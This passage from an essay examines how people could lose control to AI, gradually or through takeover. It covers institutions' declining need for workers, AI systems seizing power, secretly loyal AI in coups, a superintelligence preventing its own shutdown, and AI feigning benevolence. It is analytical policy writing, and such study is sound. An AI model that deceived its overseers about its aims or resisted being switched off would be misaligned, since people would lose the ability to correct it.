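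Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They have educated their populations and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. Countries that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to give them less say in government. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to rely on taxes from AI. Automated police and soldiers would also make protest less of a threat to governments, and they wouldn't refuse an order as a person might.

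Ideas have also needed people to spread. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, recommend and read on its own, so an idea might spread because it suits AI systems, regardless of how it affects people. An early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material went into the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character with a few lines of prompting.

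People may struggle to use one institution to correct another. If the government shared out the profits from AI, for instance, it would gain power over the citizens who lived on those payments, and they would lose influence over it. AI companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against such measures.

### How strong the argument is

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that institutions will need people less, but it is less certain that those institutions would then stop serving people. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because workers expect to grow old themselves. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a strong democracy, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found the oil. These examples suggest that rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. But neither shows what would happen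 if hardly anyone was needed, because Norway still depends on its people's work and pensioners have working relatives who would object if the government abandoned them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A serious failure could interrupt that progress, since voters who had gone a week without electricity would probably demand changes. But a failure could also make matters worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. The outcome could depend on whether people can manage without the AI, because those who can't restore the power supply themselves will have to ask the AI to do it.

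Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and giving people AI representatives that can bargain for them. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Limits on AI also cost money, so a country that adopted them on its own could fall behind countries that didn't.

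### Takeover by AI or by a few people

People could also lose control quickly. AI systems with goals of their own might seize power, or a small group might use obedient AI to rule everyone else.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Takeover by AI | Rule by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes power | No one in particular | AI systems | The people who command the AI |
| Whether the AI follows instructions | Usually, in each separate task | No | Yes, but only from its commanders |
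| What would help most | Rights and income that don't depend on being needed | AI that reliably accepts correction | Control of AI shared among many people |

Making AI more obedient reduces the danger of an AI takeover but could help a would-be dictator. In August 1991, officers of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. An army of obedient machines would have attacked. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also warn that someone could secretly train AI to be loyal to them, leaving a government mistaken about who controls its army.

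Gradual disempowerment would make both kinds of takeover easier. If AI has already replaced most soldiers and officials, a small group needs fewer people to cooperate, and a hostile AI faces fewer people who could resist it. Fallback capacity helps somewhat against a small group, because people who can run the power grid can also go on strike. It would help much less against a superintelligence willing and able to stop anyone from switching it off.

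### Whether people can direct systems abler than themselves

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, traces their disagreement with people who worry about superintelligence to whether greater capability brings greater power. Many of those people assume it does, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't, so they think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

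They also expect AI to spread slowly. In slides on the subject, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Companies have to turn a model into a reliable product, and customers then have to reorganise their work around it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make it like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what people would do once machines can think for them. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and it isn't obvious what work they would move to next.

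Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a capable system has no power over a pension office until someone connects it to the office. This is compatible with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who claim that competition will keep giving people reasons to hand power over, not that capability turns into power by itself. Slow adoption gives people more time to resist this pressure but doesn't remove it, and some governments, such as that of the United Arab Emirates, want to adopt AI quickly.

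A related reply is that people already direct others who know more than they do. Shareholders own aircraft companies without knowing how to design a wing, and patients choose their surgeons. On this view, if everyone owned part of the AI economy, they could live on its profits and let more capable systems manage it.

Broad ownership would help a lot with the loss of wages, but people would have to own the right assets. Suppose a family's investments grow by 5% a year while an AI-run economy grows by 30%. After ten years the family is 63% richer, but the economy is almost 14 times as large, so the family's share of it has fallen by 88%. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical parallel of England's landed aristocracy, which started out rich but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. The family could avoid this decline by owning shares in the fast-growing companies and reinvesting most of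 the profits.

Keeping control is harder than keeping an income. Shareholders can direct an expert manager because they can sue over fraud, appoint someone else and hire other experts to check the accounts. If the manager, the auditor and every possible replacement run on similar AI, those checks are much weaker. Owners would still have legal rights, but only as long as courts and police enforced them.

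### Life under a benevolent superintelligence

If a superintelligence really was benevolent, its benefits might justify losing the ability to do without it. It could cure diseases and free people from dangerous or dull work. About 1.2 million people a year die on the roads. If AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, having people drive a twentieth of all journeys to keep in practice could cause about 60,000 deaths a year.

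In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where machines did everything better. He thinks losing paid work is the smaller problem, since children and retired people can live well without it. The larger problem is that many hobbies and duties would also lose their practical purpose. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and parents might find an AI better at raising their children.

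Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People would have pleasure and new kinds of experience, and could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out help, as climbers do when they refuse to take a helicopter to the summit. They would still have some purposes they didn't need to invent, because nobody else can honour a person's family traditions or keep their promises to friends for them.

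This is a good answer to the fear that life would be empty, and many people with exhausting jobs would gladly accept such a future. But Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that the arrival of superintelligence has gone well. People deciding whether to give up their ability to manage without it wouldn't yet know whether it had, and a system that was only pretending to be benevolent could look the same to them as a benevolent one. A benevolent system could help by training people to manage without it and telling them honestly what the training would require of them.

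### How the route changes the handover

Institutions would have time to find faults and adapt during a long human-level stage, but their dependence on AI could grow unnoticed. If AI jumped to superintelligence instead, more people would still know how to do the work, but they would have little time to use that knowledge.

Suppose the electricity company still replaces none of the operators who leave, and needs three years to find a serious fault in how it uses AI, agree on a remedy and carry it out.

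| Length of the human-level stage | Operators left at the end, out of 200 | Three-year corrections completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 97 | 3 |
| One year | 186 | 0 |

The company can avoid the loss in the first row by replacing the 14 or so operators who leave each year and keeping all 200 in practice. It would then finish the long stage with its staff intact and three corrections made. In the second row, it can do nothing to get more time. A long stage is therefore better for anyone who will pay for fallback capacity, but the advantage is smaller, and might disappear, for those who won't.

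A jump may also leave less fallback capacity than the table suggests. AI's abilities are uneven, so it could take over much of the planning and forecasting years before it becomes competent at its weakest skill. People would then be out of practice at those jobs when the jump came. Once superintelligence arrived, companies might dismiss operators much faster than 7% a year because keeping them would seem pointless.

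The argument depends on how fast people lose skills and how fast institutions correct mistakes, and researchers could measure both. They could compare hospitals that have used AI for one, five and ten years by switching the AI off for a day and again for a month. If doctors with ten years of AI use recovered their skills within days, gradual dependence would be less dangerous than it seems. Testing doctors who trained with AI from the start would be even more informative. Utilities and benefits offices could run similar drills, and their staff records would show whether they had stopped replacing people who could take over from the AI when those people left.

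The evidence on how fast institutions correct mistakes is mixed. METR reported on the Hugging Face attack within weeks, but Australia took years to end Robodebt. A one-year stage of human-level AI would have ended long before then. The Australian case is also a reason not to rely too much on a long stage, because officials had time and legal warnings and still didn't act.
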